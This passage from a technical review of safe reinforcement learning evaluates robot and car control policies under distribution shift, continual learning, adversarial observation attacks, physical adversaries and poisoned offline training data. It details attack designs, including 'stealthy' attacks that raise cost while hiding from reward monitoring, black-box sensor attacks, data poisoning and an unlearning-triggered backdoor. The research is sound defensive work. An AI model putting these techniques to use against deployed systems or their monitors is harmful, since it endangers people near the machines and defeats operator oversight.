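Fujimoto and colleagues tried both methods on agents pretrained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to play nine Atari games. The disturbance altered the screen image in a direction calculated from the agent's network, so it is an adversarial attack in the sense used here, although they call it a distribution shift.

In the controlled test, the attack began at the fiftieth of 100 games and continued to the end. Reward generally fell further as the perturbation budget grew. PPO mostly did as badly as A2C or worse, and it lost far more reward in Qbert and Space Invaders. When the attacks came at random moments, PPO had higher forecasts than A2C, but the intervals were clearly separate only in Pong.

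Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that A2C is more robust to constant attack and that PPO recovers well between attacks. As with the gaps in the diabetes study, part of this difference may come from the starting levels, because PPO scores higher than A2C in all of these games when there is no attack. Applied to cost, their rule for choosing the better algorithm would rank a robot whose cost rises from 40 to 42 above one whose cost rises from 4 to 19, although only the second stays within a budget of 25.

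The multi-agent test used a simulator in which five agents control buildings that share an electricity supply. Replacing one or two of them with agents trained in a different group made little difference to the reward, but replacing three reduced it sharply. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one reduced it even more. The reward includes a shared penalty whenever the voltage leaves its permitted range, so the drop may be partly a safety failure and partly ordinary inefficiency. Repeating the comparison on voltage violations alone would separate the two.

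### Agents that keep learning

All of these policies had stopped learning. A robot that keeps learning can adapt to the wet floor, but it may do harm while it adapts. It may also lose what it learned about the dry floor, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define the problem as a non-stationary constrained Markov decision process. This is a sequence of CMDPs, called tasks, with the same states and actions. Each task may have its own dynamics, rewards, costs and budget. With a single type of cost, an agent learning task $\tau$ should solve

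$$\max_\pi V^{(\tau)}_\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad
\begin{cases}
V^{(\kappa)}_\pi(s) \ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s) - \delta & \text{for every earlier task } \kappa,\\[2pt]
V^{C,(\kappa)}_\pi(s) \le d^{(\kappa)} & \text{for every earlier task and the current one.}
\end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is expected discounted reward, $V^C$ is expected discounted cost and $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the policy the agent had reached on task $\kappa$. The first condition allows reward on an old task to fall by at most $\delta$. The second requires cost on every old task to stay within that task's budget. Both conditions must hold from every state $s$, which is stricter than a limit on the average episode.

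Coursey and colleagues assume that changes are sudden and that the agent knows when one happens. Their three benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | What changes | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged HalfCheetah | A two-legged runner loses its front or back leg, or gets it back, every million steps | 1 if it runs faster than 3.21 m/s |
| Damaged Ant | A four-legged robot loses both front or both back legs, or gets them back, every million steps | 1 if it moves faster than 2.62 m/s |
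| Safe Continual World | A robot arm moves on from closing a faucet to pushing a button to closing a drawer, every two million steps | The tilt, in degrees, of a coffee mug standing in its way |

The undamaged runner and ant each appear four times and every other task twice, so the agent has to return to conditions it has met before. The damage is drastic because Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) had found in an earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, that a single policy could cope with milder changes, such as altered mass or friction. We can therefore learn little from these benchmarks about how agents handle slow wear.

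### The three measures

Total cost adds up the cost of every training step on a task and divides by $N$, the number of visits to that task. Forgetting compares the reward at the end of one visit with the reward at the start of the next, each averaged over 20 episodes. Normalised forgetting divides the mean of these drops by the range of rewards the agent covered in learning:

$$\text{total cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t c_t, \qquad \text{forgetting} = r_{\text{final}} - r_{\text{immediate}}, \qquad \text{normalised} = \frac{\text{mean forgetting}}{|r_{\text{final task}} - r_{\text{initial}}|} .$$

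Suppose the small robot starts with a reward of 0 on the dry floor and has reached 20 when the floor gets wet. When the floor dries again, its reward starts at 14 and eventually reaches 24. Its forgetting is 20 − 14 = 6, and its normalised forgetting is 6 / 24 = 0.25. A negative value would mean the robot earned a higher reward when it returned to the dry floor than just before the floor got wet.

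The 2025 paper instead divided by the final reward of the previous visit. One method's forgetting score on the undamaged ant was −507% because the method had learned so little on its early visits that any later progress was large by comparison.

### Damaged runners

Coursey and colleagues trained eight algorithms with five seeds each. Three of them, CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, enforce a cost budget. CPPO-PID is a version of PPO-Lag that also adjusts its penalty according to how fast cost is rising. Two others try to prevent forgetting. Experience replay mixes old data into each update, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates which network weights mattered most on earlier tasks and penalises changes to them. Safe EWC adds a safety term by subtracting five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC keeps the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights associated with costly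 behaviour. On Damaged HalfCheetah, the averages over the three tasks were:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
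| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

CPO's cost was 93% lower than PPO's, but it forgot more than twice as much. Protecting old weights without a cost term left cost almost as high as PPO's. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and nearly the lowest forgetting. Experience replay forgot slightly less, but it had learned very little to forget, much like PCPO in the diabetes study.

Safe EWC's lead over CPO in the table is uncertain, because its cost has a standard deviation of 452 and the two methods differ by about 100. On the undamaged runner, Safe EWC was clearly safer, with a total cost of 433 against CPO's 832. With the front leg missing, CPO was safer, with a cost of 39 against Safe EWC's 359. The 2025 paper reports the opposite for the same damage, with a cost of 630 for CPO and 17 for Safe EWC, so that comparison seems to depend heavily on the training settings or on chance.

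The average over tasks also hides which tasks are dangerous. PPO's 7,368 is the mean of 20,007 for the undamaged runner, 903 without the front leg and 1,196 without the back leg. A runner with one leg can rarely go fast enough to break the speed limit, so in this benchmark damage makes the robot safer by the chosen measure, and the risk comes when the robot is repaired.

The totals are also hard to relate to a budget. According to the formula, an average visit of one million steps would include 20,007 speeding steps, or about 20 per standard episode of 1,000 steps. That would be within the budget of 25 that Coursey and colleagues gave the constrained algorithms, but an agent with no reason to obey the limit is unlikely to do so well. The published totals may instead be sums of averages that the software logged at intervals. Either way, readers can use them to rank the methods but not to tell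 which ones met the budget.

### The coffee mug

Safe EWC also had the lowest cost on Damaged Ant: 312, compared with 886 for CPO. But it completed only 14% of its tasks in Safe Continual World.

| Algorithm | Success rate | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
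| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

Coursey and colleagues attribute this to a hard trade-off between safety and success in this environment, but the way they scaled the cost may have made the trade-off harder. In all three benchmarks, Safe EWC multiplied the cost by 5 and subtracted it from the reward. The runner therefore loses 5 points for each speeding step. A mug lying on its side has a cost of 90, so the arm loses 450 points at every step, which it can avoid by barely moving. The constrained algorithms kept the runner's budget of 25 because Coursey and colleagues considered a tilt of 25 degrees tolerable. But if the budget applies to the total cost over an episode, as in the usual definition, a single step at 25 degrees uses all of it.

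Forgetting here means a fall in success rate, and the normalised version is misleading when the agent almost never succeeds. CPPO-PID's −0.618 looks like the best result in the table only because a small change was divided by a tiny range. Its success rate changed by at most about one percentage point between visits.

### Forgotten constraints

None of the three measures tests whether the agent still meets the cost budgets of earlier tasks, which is the second condition in the definition. The forgetting measure uses reward or success. Total cost covers only the current training task, and when an old task returns, it doesn't separate the first costly episodes from the rest of the million steps of relearning.

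Measuring forgetting by lost reward cannot replace the missing measure of safety. A running robot that has forgotten how to run scores badly on forgetting, yet it cannot break a speed limit. A robot arm could remember how to close a drawer but forget to avoid a mug in its way. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, likewise warns that a robot can maintain its task performance while becoming less safe.

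A direct measure would freeze a copy of the policy at the end of each task and run it again on every earlier one. With $J_C^{(\kappa)}$ for the mean cost return on an earlier task $\kappa$, two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{cost forgetting} = J_C^{(\kappa)}(\pi_{\text{now}}) - J_C^{(\kappa)}(\pi_\kappa), \qquad \text{excess} = \max\big(0,\ J_C^{(\kappa)}(\pi_{\text{now}}) - d^{(\kappa)}\big).$$

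Suppose one robot's mean cost on the dry floor rises from 10 to 32 after it learns to drive on the wet floor, and another's rises from 2 to 20. They have forgotten similar amounts, 22 and 18, but with a budget of 25, only the first has an excess, which is 7.

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a design close to this one in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained a policy in simulation to move a robot arm to four targets without hitting its joint limits. They then let the policy adapt to one target at a time, on a realistic simulator and on a physical arm. After each stage they froze the policy and measured reward and cost separately, on the target it had just trained on and on the other three.

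Adapting for reward alone made the arm faster, but it overshot its targets and ran into the joint limits. Adapting for both reward and cost reduced the cost. The arm then did noticeably worse on the other targets than on the one it had practised, unless changes to important weights were penalised, in which case the difference was slight. Josifovski and colleagues used the sum of reward and cost for this last comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the decline was in safety.

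Coursey and colleagues plot cost around the moment when the arm's task changes from the faucet to the button. CPO's cost jumped at the first change and again when the button task returned later, which they interpret as CPO forgetting the safety constraint. The first jump is weak evidence of forgetting, because CPO had never practised reaching the button without touching the mug. The second is stronger evidence, because by then it had. Safe EWC's cost did not jump, but its arm rarely completed the task and so had fewer chances to knock anything over.

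### Peak cost and recovery time

A jump like CPO's requires two more measures. Peak cost is the highest episode cost in a stated period after a change. Recovery time is the number of episodes before cost falls back within the budget and stays there for a stated number of episodes, so that one lucky episode does not count as recovery.

Suppose the floor turns wet and, over the next ten episodes, one robot has costs of 90, 60, 35, 20, 15, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 12. Another has a cost of 28 in every episode, so both total 280. The first robot's cost peaks at 90 but stays within a budget of 25 from the fourth episode on. The second's peaks at only 28 but exceeds the budget in every episode. An operator who can keep people away for the first few episodes would prefer the first robot, and an operator whose robot cannot survive 90 steps in a hazard would prefer the second.

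Both measures should be calculated for each run before averaging. If five runs peak in five different episodes, the average curve has a lower and wider peak than any individual run's curve.

Few studies report recovery time. *CSPO* reports it alongside the share of reward the agent keeps while recovering, which would reveal a robot that recovers by standing still. However, the safety breaches in that work come from the learning process, in an environment that does not change. Timing recovery from the moment the environment changes would adapt the measure to changing environments.

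Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tests a simulated car that merges onto a motorway while traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise change. The system tightens its safety limits when it forecasts a larger change than it has recently recovered from. Under strong changes, an unconstrained agent had 165.10 time steps with a violation, an agent with fixed limits had 4.76 and the adaptive system had 1.55. The fixed limits thus achieved most of the improvement. The adaptive limits removed about two thirds of the remaining violations but reduced reward by a further 8%. The system also reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do. Although the method uses recovery to set its limits, Tomashevskiy reports only violations, reward and distance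 from other cars, not recovery time or peak cost. It is therefore unclear whether the adaptive system's violations were isolated or came in a burst after one difficult change.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper by the same author, comes closer by counting violations in short windows aligned with the changes and adding measures of peak and tail risk. In the same merging task, the method reduced violations mainly within those windows. A shield was the more cautious option for limiting peak and tail risk, while a penalty during learning brought further reductions just after a change.

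Tomashevskiy also estimates the largest change from which the agent can recover in time. The estimate is a chosen quantile of the sizes of past changes after which violations fell below a target rate within a set period. It is useful because an operator could compare it with the changes expected in service. But it leaves out changes from which the agent failed to recover, so unless the quantile is low, it can include sizes of change at which the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Plotting the share of successful recoveries against the size of the change would avoid this problem.

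The traffic in that experiment also changes too quickly to measure recovery cleanly. Conditions have a 50% chance of switching at every time step, so each set of conditions lasts two steps on average. Another change follows within five steps 97% of the time. A violation in that window could result from either change, and the agent never has a stable period in which to show that it has recovered. The million-step tasks of Coursey and colleagues are better for measuring recovery because they leave ample time for it.

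## Tests under adversarial attack

In an attack test, an algorithm searches for the disturbance that does the most damage to one particular policy. Apart from the attacks on the Atari agents, the disturbances described so far did not depend on the policy being tested. An attack test's result depends heavily on the powers the tester gives the attacker, so a report of the test has to state them.

### What the attacker sees, changes and wants

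A description of an adversarial test should first state how much access the attacker has. A "white-box" attacker has the policy's network and can calculate how each small change in an observation would change the action. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024), attacks that use such calculations are the greatest threat to neural networks when the attacker can see the model. A "black-box" attacker does not have access to the network.

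The report should also state whether the attacker alters the observations (for example, by tampering with a robot's lidar) or the dynamics (for example, by pushing the robot).

Most of the tests below measure the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, in $\ell_\infty$ distance. This means that at every step, the attacker may change every number in the observation by up to $\varepsilon$.

The attacker's goal can be either to do as much harm as possible within a fixed budget or to find the smallest change that causes a given harm. For the small robot, testers would report either the highest cost that lidar errors of 5 centimetres can cause or the smallest error that pushes the mean cost above 25. An operator can compare that smallest error with the sensor's rated accuracy. Testers can approximate it by repeating the first kind of test at several values of $\varepsilon$, which gives a severity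 curve.

### Tempting policies

Attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning usually aim to lower the reward, but an attack can do this without exposing any safety failure. If false lidar readings make the robot drive in small circles far from any hazard, the attack succeeds because the robot earns no reward, yet the robot's cost is zero because it hits nothing.

Attack measures designed for safety begin with *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023. Its central idea is the tempting policy, which earns more reward than the best policy that satisfies the cost constraint. Every tempting policy must break the constraint, because no policy that satisfies it can earn more than the best one that does. An attacker who tricks an optimal safe policy into earning more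 reward therefore also makes it unsafe.

Liu and colleagues also show why an optimal policy has no safety margin. Suppose the small robot can take a detour, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 15, or a shortcut, with a reward of 30 and a cost of 65. With a cost budget of 25, it gets the most reward by taking the shortcut in one episode out of five. Its mean cost is then exactly 25 and its mean reward is 22. Whenever tempting policies exist and the robot can mix routes like this, the best safe policy uses the whole cost budget, so any attack that adds cost breaks the constraint.

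Two measures follow. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's rule for altering observations and $\pi\circ\nu$ the policy acting on the altered ones. With $J_C$ and $J_R$ for expected cost and reward returns,

$$\text{effectiveness} = J_C(\pi\circ\nu) - J_C(\pi), \qquad \text{reward stealthiness} = J_R(\pi\circ\nu) - J_R(\pi).$$

An attack is effective if it raises cost. It is stealthy if it doesn't lower reward, because an operator who monitors only task performance would notice nothing wrong. The definitions use discounted returns, but the results below are undiscounted totals per episode.

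### Six attacks on one car

Liu and colleagues tested several attacks on the same trained policies. In the Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost when it crosses one or exceeds a speed limit. They trained the car with PPO-Lag and a cost budget of 5 per 200-step episode. Each result is an average over 50 episodes for each of five training seeds, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

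The random attack draws errors uniformly within the perturbation budget. The action-difference attack picks the observation that changes the policy's choice of action the most, and a selective version does so only in states where the expected cost is high. The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks use a critic, a network that estimates the cost or reward still to come after a given action. For the maximum-cost attack, the altered observation is

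$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\|\tilde s - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big].$$

The policy receives the false observation $\tilde s$, but the critic $Q_C$ scores the resulting action in the true state $s$. The search follows the gradient of this score and stays within the budget. The maximum-reward attack replaces $Q_C$ with a reward critic, and the minimum-reward attack uses the same critic to search for the lowest reward.

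| Attack | Reward | Cost | Effectiveness | Reward stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560.86 | 0.16 | | |
| Minimum reward | 496.65 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −64.21 |
| Action difference | 500.72 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −60.14 |
| Action difference, selective | 559.45 | 3.70 | 3.54 | −1.41 |
| Random | 552.54 | 16.66 | 16.50 | −8.32 |
| Maximum cost | 624.92 | 184.04 | 183.88 | 64.06 |
| Maximum reward | 625.12 | 184.08 | 183.92 | 64.26 |

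Under the maximum-reward attack, cost rose from 0.16 to 184.08, or nearly one unit per step. Reward also rose 11%, from 560.86 to 625.12, so the car appeared to be doing its job better than usual. The two attacks that reduced reward the most made the car slightly safer. A tester who relied on them would have concluded that the policy stays safe under attack, although random noise was enough to push it over its cost budget.

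The car's cost without an attack was far below the budget of 5, so an exhausted budget cannot explain its weakness. More likely, it had learned to drive just below the speed limit, where a slight misreading is enough to make it exceed it.

The comparison was not quite even, because the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks had 200 search steps per observation and the action-difference attacks had 60. More steps for the action-difference attacks would probably not have closed a gap this large, since the basic version was pushing the car to drive more slowly.

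Both measures need careful interpretation. An attack can have positive effectiveness without making the policy break its constraint. The selective attack, for example, added 3.54 to the cost but left it within budget. It also fails the stealthiness test because it lowered reward by 1.41, although no operator would notice a drop of a quarter of one percent. A rise in reward, however large, always counts as stealthy. Liu and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people set alarms for a vehicle that arrives late, not for one that arrives early. That is reasonable for most tasks, but less so for a car with a speed limit, where an unusually quick run is a warning sign.

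The maximum-reward attack is not always stealthy in practice. In Car-Circle, where the car should follow a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, the attack raised cost from 1.32 to 89.23 but cut reward from 446.83 to 296.17. The theoretical result applies only when the attack raises the reward of an optimal policy.

### The problem of weak attacks

An attack test can prove that a policy is unsafe by finding observations that lead it to cause harm, but it cannot prove that a policy is safe. If the policy causes little harm under attack, it may be robust, or the search may have missed a better attack.

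The results on Drone-Run show how misleading it can be to test with only one attack. Drone-Run is the same task with a simulated drone, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.025 and episodes of 100 steps. The table gives the mean cost of policies that Liu and colleagues trained in four ways. All four had a cost of zero without an attack.

| Observations during training | Random | Action difference | Action difference, selective | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
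|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20.53 | 48.30 | 1.76 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Random noise | 1.22 | 5.62 | 31.36 | 0.04 | 33.31 |
| Under maximum-cost attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 13.48 |
| Under maximum-reward attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.58 | 6.62 |

Testing a policy with only one attack can make it look safer than it is. The policy trained with random noise had the lowest cost of the four under the maximum-cost attack, 0.04, but two other attacks with the same perturbation budget raised its cost to 31.36 and 33.31, more than six times the cost budget. The maximum-cost attack also cut the policy's reward from 343 to 265, so the false observations apparently slowed the drone down.

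An attack designed to maximise cost can produce almost none because it chooses each observation separately, rather than searching for the worst sequence over a whole episode. It makes each choice using a critic that estimates future cost as if the policy will receive accurate observations from the next step on. These estimates may also be wrong for unusual states.

The same problem limits a guarantee that Liu and colleagues give for training under attack. If a policy stays within its cost budget under the true maximum-cost attack, it does so under every attack with the same perturbation budget. This guarantee does not carry over to the practical version of the maximum-cost attack. The policy in the third row of the table had a cost of 3.00 under that version, within its budget of 5, but 13.48 under the maximum-reward attack, so the practical attack was far from the true maximum. Proving a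 limit on the cost that any attacker can cause takes a different method, and Liu and colleagues also derive such bounds.

Two checks can expose a weak attack. A designed attack should do at least as much harm as random noise, and the highest cost it finds should not fall as the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can always repeat what worked with a smaller one. The most useful single number is the highest cost across several attacks, each computed anew for the policy being tested.

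### What adversarial training gains and gives up

In adversarial training, an attacker alters the observations while the agent is learning. Liu and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ gradually to its final value, because a strong attacker at the start can stop the agent from exploring. The next table uses their results for six tasks to compare ordinary training with training under the maximum-reward attack. Under the highest-cost rule, each cost is the highest mean across the random attack, the two action-difference attacks and the two critic-based maximising attacks.

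| Task | Highest cost, ordinary training | Highest cost, adversarial training | Nominal reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.08 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 79.00 | 6.62 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 120.68 | 1.56 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 89.23 | 2.21 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 42.04 | 12.33 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 80.59 | 5.72 | 34% |

Adversarial training reduced the highest cost by at least 70% in every task, and by more than 90% in all but Drone-Circle, but that cost still exceeded the budget of 5 in three of the six tasks. It also reduced the policy's reward without an attack by 11% to 49%. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how bad a violation would be.

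The action-difference attack produced the highest cost in Drone-Circle under both kinds of training, but it was among the weakest attacks in Car-Run. A ranking of attacks from one task is therefore not reliable for another.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested with the same $\varepsilon$, so their results show how well a policy handles disturbances of the size it was trained on. A test with a larger $\varepsilon$ would be needed to see whether its safety declines gradually or collapses. They also excluded from their ranking any policy whose nominal reward was below 30% of the ordinary policy's. This rule matters because some training runs produced a drone that barely moved, earned a reward of 0.3 and had a cost of zero under every attack.

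Attacking an agent during training is difficult in practice. Even safe training data is hard to collect for a physical machine, and *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-Policy Data* points out that collecting data under attack may be expensive or prohibitively dangerous. It proposes a method that learns a robust policy from data recorded without any attack.

### Attackers who cannot see the policy

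All the designed attacks above use the policy's own network, and most use its critics too. Someone attacking a delivery robot in the street would rarely have access to either. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested how much this lack of access protects the robot.

The policy is a black box to the attacker, who has no access to its network or critics and cannot try out inputs on it in advance. The attacker builds stand-in models from 20 recorded episodes of safe driving and a simulator of the same task. During the attack, it can read each observation sent from the sensors to the policy and alter every number in it within the perturbation budget.

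Fan and colleagues attacked one policy in each of five simulated tasks, at three perturbation budgets, with 50 episodes per condition. Their baselines were two kinds of random noise that required as little access as their attack. For comparison, they also ran attacks that use the policy's network or critics, including the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

Keeping a policy's network secret is weak protection against attack. The black-box attack, which works without access to that network, caused a higher cost than both kinds of random noise in 12 of the 15 conditions. In seven of those 12, it also caused a higher cost than the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. At the largest perturbation budgets, mean cost per episode rose from 0.10 to 256.62 in Car-Run and from 1.14 to 124.80 in Car-Circle.

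Random noise did more harm than the black-box attack in the other three conditions (Car-Run at the smallest perturbation budget and Drone-Run at the two smallest). By the check described earlier, the attack was weak in those conditions, so its low costs are little evidence of how robust the policies are.

Keeping recordings of the deployed robot secret may not help much either. When Fan and colleagues built the attack from recordings of a different safe policy for the same task, the median ratio of the resulting cost to the original attack's cost was 1.03. In Car-Run, some attacks worked only with the borrowed recordings, because the policy's own recordings contained too few violations for the attacker's models to learn what to aim for.

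Reward was a poor warning sign in these tests. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the attack raised cost from 0.01 to 11.93 while reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. In Drone-Run, both cost and reward rose as the perturbation budget grew. Reward at the largest budget was 963.9, still below the 1,137 without an attack, so an operator who knew the normal reward could have noticed that attack.

Cost per episode can also be misleading if an attack ends the episode early. In Drone-Circle, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. The total cost per episode fell at the larger values of $\varepsilon$ because drones that crashed early had less time to accumulate cost. MetaDrive's cost counts only speeding, so leaving the road ends the episode without adding any cost. Fan and colleagues therefore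 also report the cost per step and the rate of early endings. In a later experiment on a physical robot, they counted every step not driven after the robot left the track as a violation, so that ending early would not lower the count.

### Retesting the hardened policies

Fan and colleagues also attacked policies that Liu's group had released, including adversarially trained ones. They used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.10, twice the value the original paper gives for training the car and four times the value for the drone. In Car-Circle, the policy trained under the maximum-reward attack had a cost of 66.6, against 96.8 for the ordinary policy. In Drone-Run, the policy trained under that attack did worse than the ordinary one, with a cost of 210.3 against 65.6. Robustness to perturbations of the size used in training evidently did not extend to much larger ones.

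Another kind of defence did better. It penalises the policy during training for changing its actions when an attacker alters the observation. The best version, which uses the maximum-cost attack to alter the observations, cut the cost to 0.8 in Car-Circle and 0.0 in Drone-Run. It also reduced nominal reward, by about half in Drone-Run, from 1,137 to 553.

Fan and colleagues' result reverses the earlier ranking. When Liu and colleagues tested the same defence in Car-Circle with half the perturbation budget, the maximum-cost attack produced a cost of 91.07, against 1.44 for the adversarially trained policy. The difference may be due to chance, because Fan and colleagues tested one policy for each defence, while the earlier figures average five. But the black-box attack may also be weak against this type of policy. Giving it the policy's gradients raised the cost only to 7.5, so lack of access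 cannot be the whole explanation, but the attack may have a poorly chosen target. Running both sets of attacks on the same policies at the same budgets would settle the question.

Leaving a margin seems to help. Car-Run policies trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned 721 to 794 in reward, compared with 853 for the ordinary policy. Fan and colleagues could not raise the FOCOPS policies' cost above zero at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.10 or less. At 0.20, the cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. This fits the suspicion that the ordinary policy was vulnerable because it drove so close to the limit.

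### Separate adversaries for safety and performance

An attacker can also act on the robot's body instead of its sensors. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained two adversaries that apply disturbing forces in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, one to break the safety constraint and the other to reduce reward. In one task, a cart must reach a target while keeping its pole nearly upright, and an adversary can push the cart with up to half of the cart's own maximum force.

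The safety requirement is also stricter than a cost budget, because it must hold at every step. For some starting states, no policy can meet it against the strongest adversary. Li and colleagues define the "robust invariant set" as the states from which some policy can stay safe whatever the adversary does. If an episode starts outside this set, a violation is not evidence against the policy. Their algorithm, DRAC, optimizes for reward inside its estimate of the set and only for limiting the violation outside it.

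Each policy ran under three conditions: no adversary, the safety adversary and the performance adversary. Comparing them shows whether a policy fails on its own or only under a particular attack. Two safe reinforcement learning methods, SAC-Lag and RAC, met the safety constraint with no adversary but violated it under both adversaries. An attack aimed only at reward can therefore cause safety failures in some tasks, although it made the car in Car-Run safer. DRAC and a simpler version trained only against the safety adversary stayed safe in all three conditions, but the simpler version earned less reward. The results appear only as training curves, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

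Every policy in these tests faced the adversaries that had learned by attacking DRAC. These adversaries respond to the state of the system, but not to which policy is controlling it. For SAC-Lag and RAC, the test was therefore closer to a harsh distribution shift than to an attack in the sense used here. Their failures are still real, and an adversary trained against each of them might have done more harm. The good results are less certain, because DRAC had practised against these same adversaries and the simpler version never faced one fitted to its own weaknesses after training. A stronger test would freeze each policy and then train a new adversary against it.

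### Are small changes a real threat?

An attacker who can rewrite every number that reaches a robot's policy has already broken deep into the system. Such an attacker would have little reason to respect a limit of 0.05, or to alter observations at all instead of sending commands straight to the motors. In a physical experiment by Fan and colleagues, an attack drove a small robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise of the same size never did so in five. But the attack altered the numbers that the robot's software had already extracted from the camera image, along with the measured speed and turning rate. The experiment therefore assumes that the attacker controls that software, and it does not show that anyone could achieve the same by tampering with what the camera sees.

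An attacker may prefer a small change because it is harder to detect. Software that checks whether sensor readings are plausible would reject a lidar reading that suddenly shows an empty room, but not one that is off by 5 centimetres.

Liu and colleagues argue instead that the altered observations also represent ordinary sensor errors and mistakes by the software that interprets the sensors. This makes the test relevant to robots that nobody will attack. But sensor errors are not chosen to harm the policy. In Car-Run, random errors within the perturbation budget raised cost by 16.50, while the worst attack raised it by 183.92. For a sensor with independent errors at each step, the figure for random errors is a much better forecast.

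Real errors are often not independent, though. If somebody mounts the small robot's lidar slightly crooked, hazards on one side may appear 5 centimetres too far away at every step. Such an error can resemble an attack because it pushes the robot the same way each time, and the resulting harm could be anywhere up to the worst case. Testing a set of constant errors, one for each sensor and direction, would add little work to the random and adversarial tests.

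The perturbation budget also needs a physical meaning. Fan and colleagues apply the same $\varepsilon$ to every number in an observation, whatever its units, so 0.05 might be a trivial error in one measurement and a serious one in another. They note that their budgets are therefore specific to each environment. An attack with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 in MetaDrive is not necessarily milder than one of 0.05 in Car-Run. Setting a separate limit for each sensor, based on its measured errors, would make the results easier to interpret.

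### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a policy before deployment. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed dataset, is especially vulnerable because the agent cannot check the recorded costs against experience. In a data-poisoning test, researchers add harmful episodes to the dataset, train the policy and then measure its cost in the nominal environment. The amount of poisoned data, usually given as a percentage of the dataset, replaces $\varepsilon$.

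Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026), in *Safe-RULE*, tested four offline algorithms on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks by poisoning the training data. They trained adversarial policies to produce episodes with high cost, high reward or low reward, then relabelled these episodes with zero cost and high reward so that dangerous driving looked ideal. The poisoned episodes made up 5% or 15% of the data.

The defence, called unlearning, adjusts the trained policy to remove the influence of the poisoned episodes without retraining it from scratch. The table shows its effect against high-cost poison in PointGoal, a task similar to the running example, in which a small robot has to reach a goal among hazards.

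| Algorithm | Cost, 5% poison | Reward, 5% poison | Cost, 15% poison | Reward, 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 31.1 → 17.5 | 13.9 → 18.3 | 69.0 → 23.9 | 15.8 → 14.6 |
| CPQ | 42.1 → 4.7 | 0.1 → 12.6 | 42.1 → 21.9 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| BEAR-Lag | 208.0 → 8.9 | 0.0 → 9.5 | 262.1 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 9.1 |
| COptiDICE | 64.3 → 17.1 | 14.2 → 12.7 | 45.3 → 22.7 | 16.7 → 8.7 |

Unlearning reduced the cost in all eight cases here, but sometimes also reduced the reward. With 15% of the data poisoned, the robot trained with CPQ became safer but still earned almost no reward. For CPQ, unlearning took 5.5 minutes, compared with 132 minutes for retraining on clean data.

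The results also show that cost alone is a poor measure of the damage. In AntVelocity, a task with a speed limit for a four-legged robot, CPQ's poisoned policies had a cost of almost zero and rewards of about −3,000. The poison had ruined the robot's ability to walk forwards, so it never broke the speed limit.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the poisoned episodes are already known, but identifying them may be the hardest part in practice. They also acknowledge that the repaired policy may not fully match one trained on clean data. An attacker can also target the repair process. *UBA-ORL* (2026) studies backdoors in offline reinforcement learning that are activated by unlearning.

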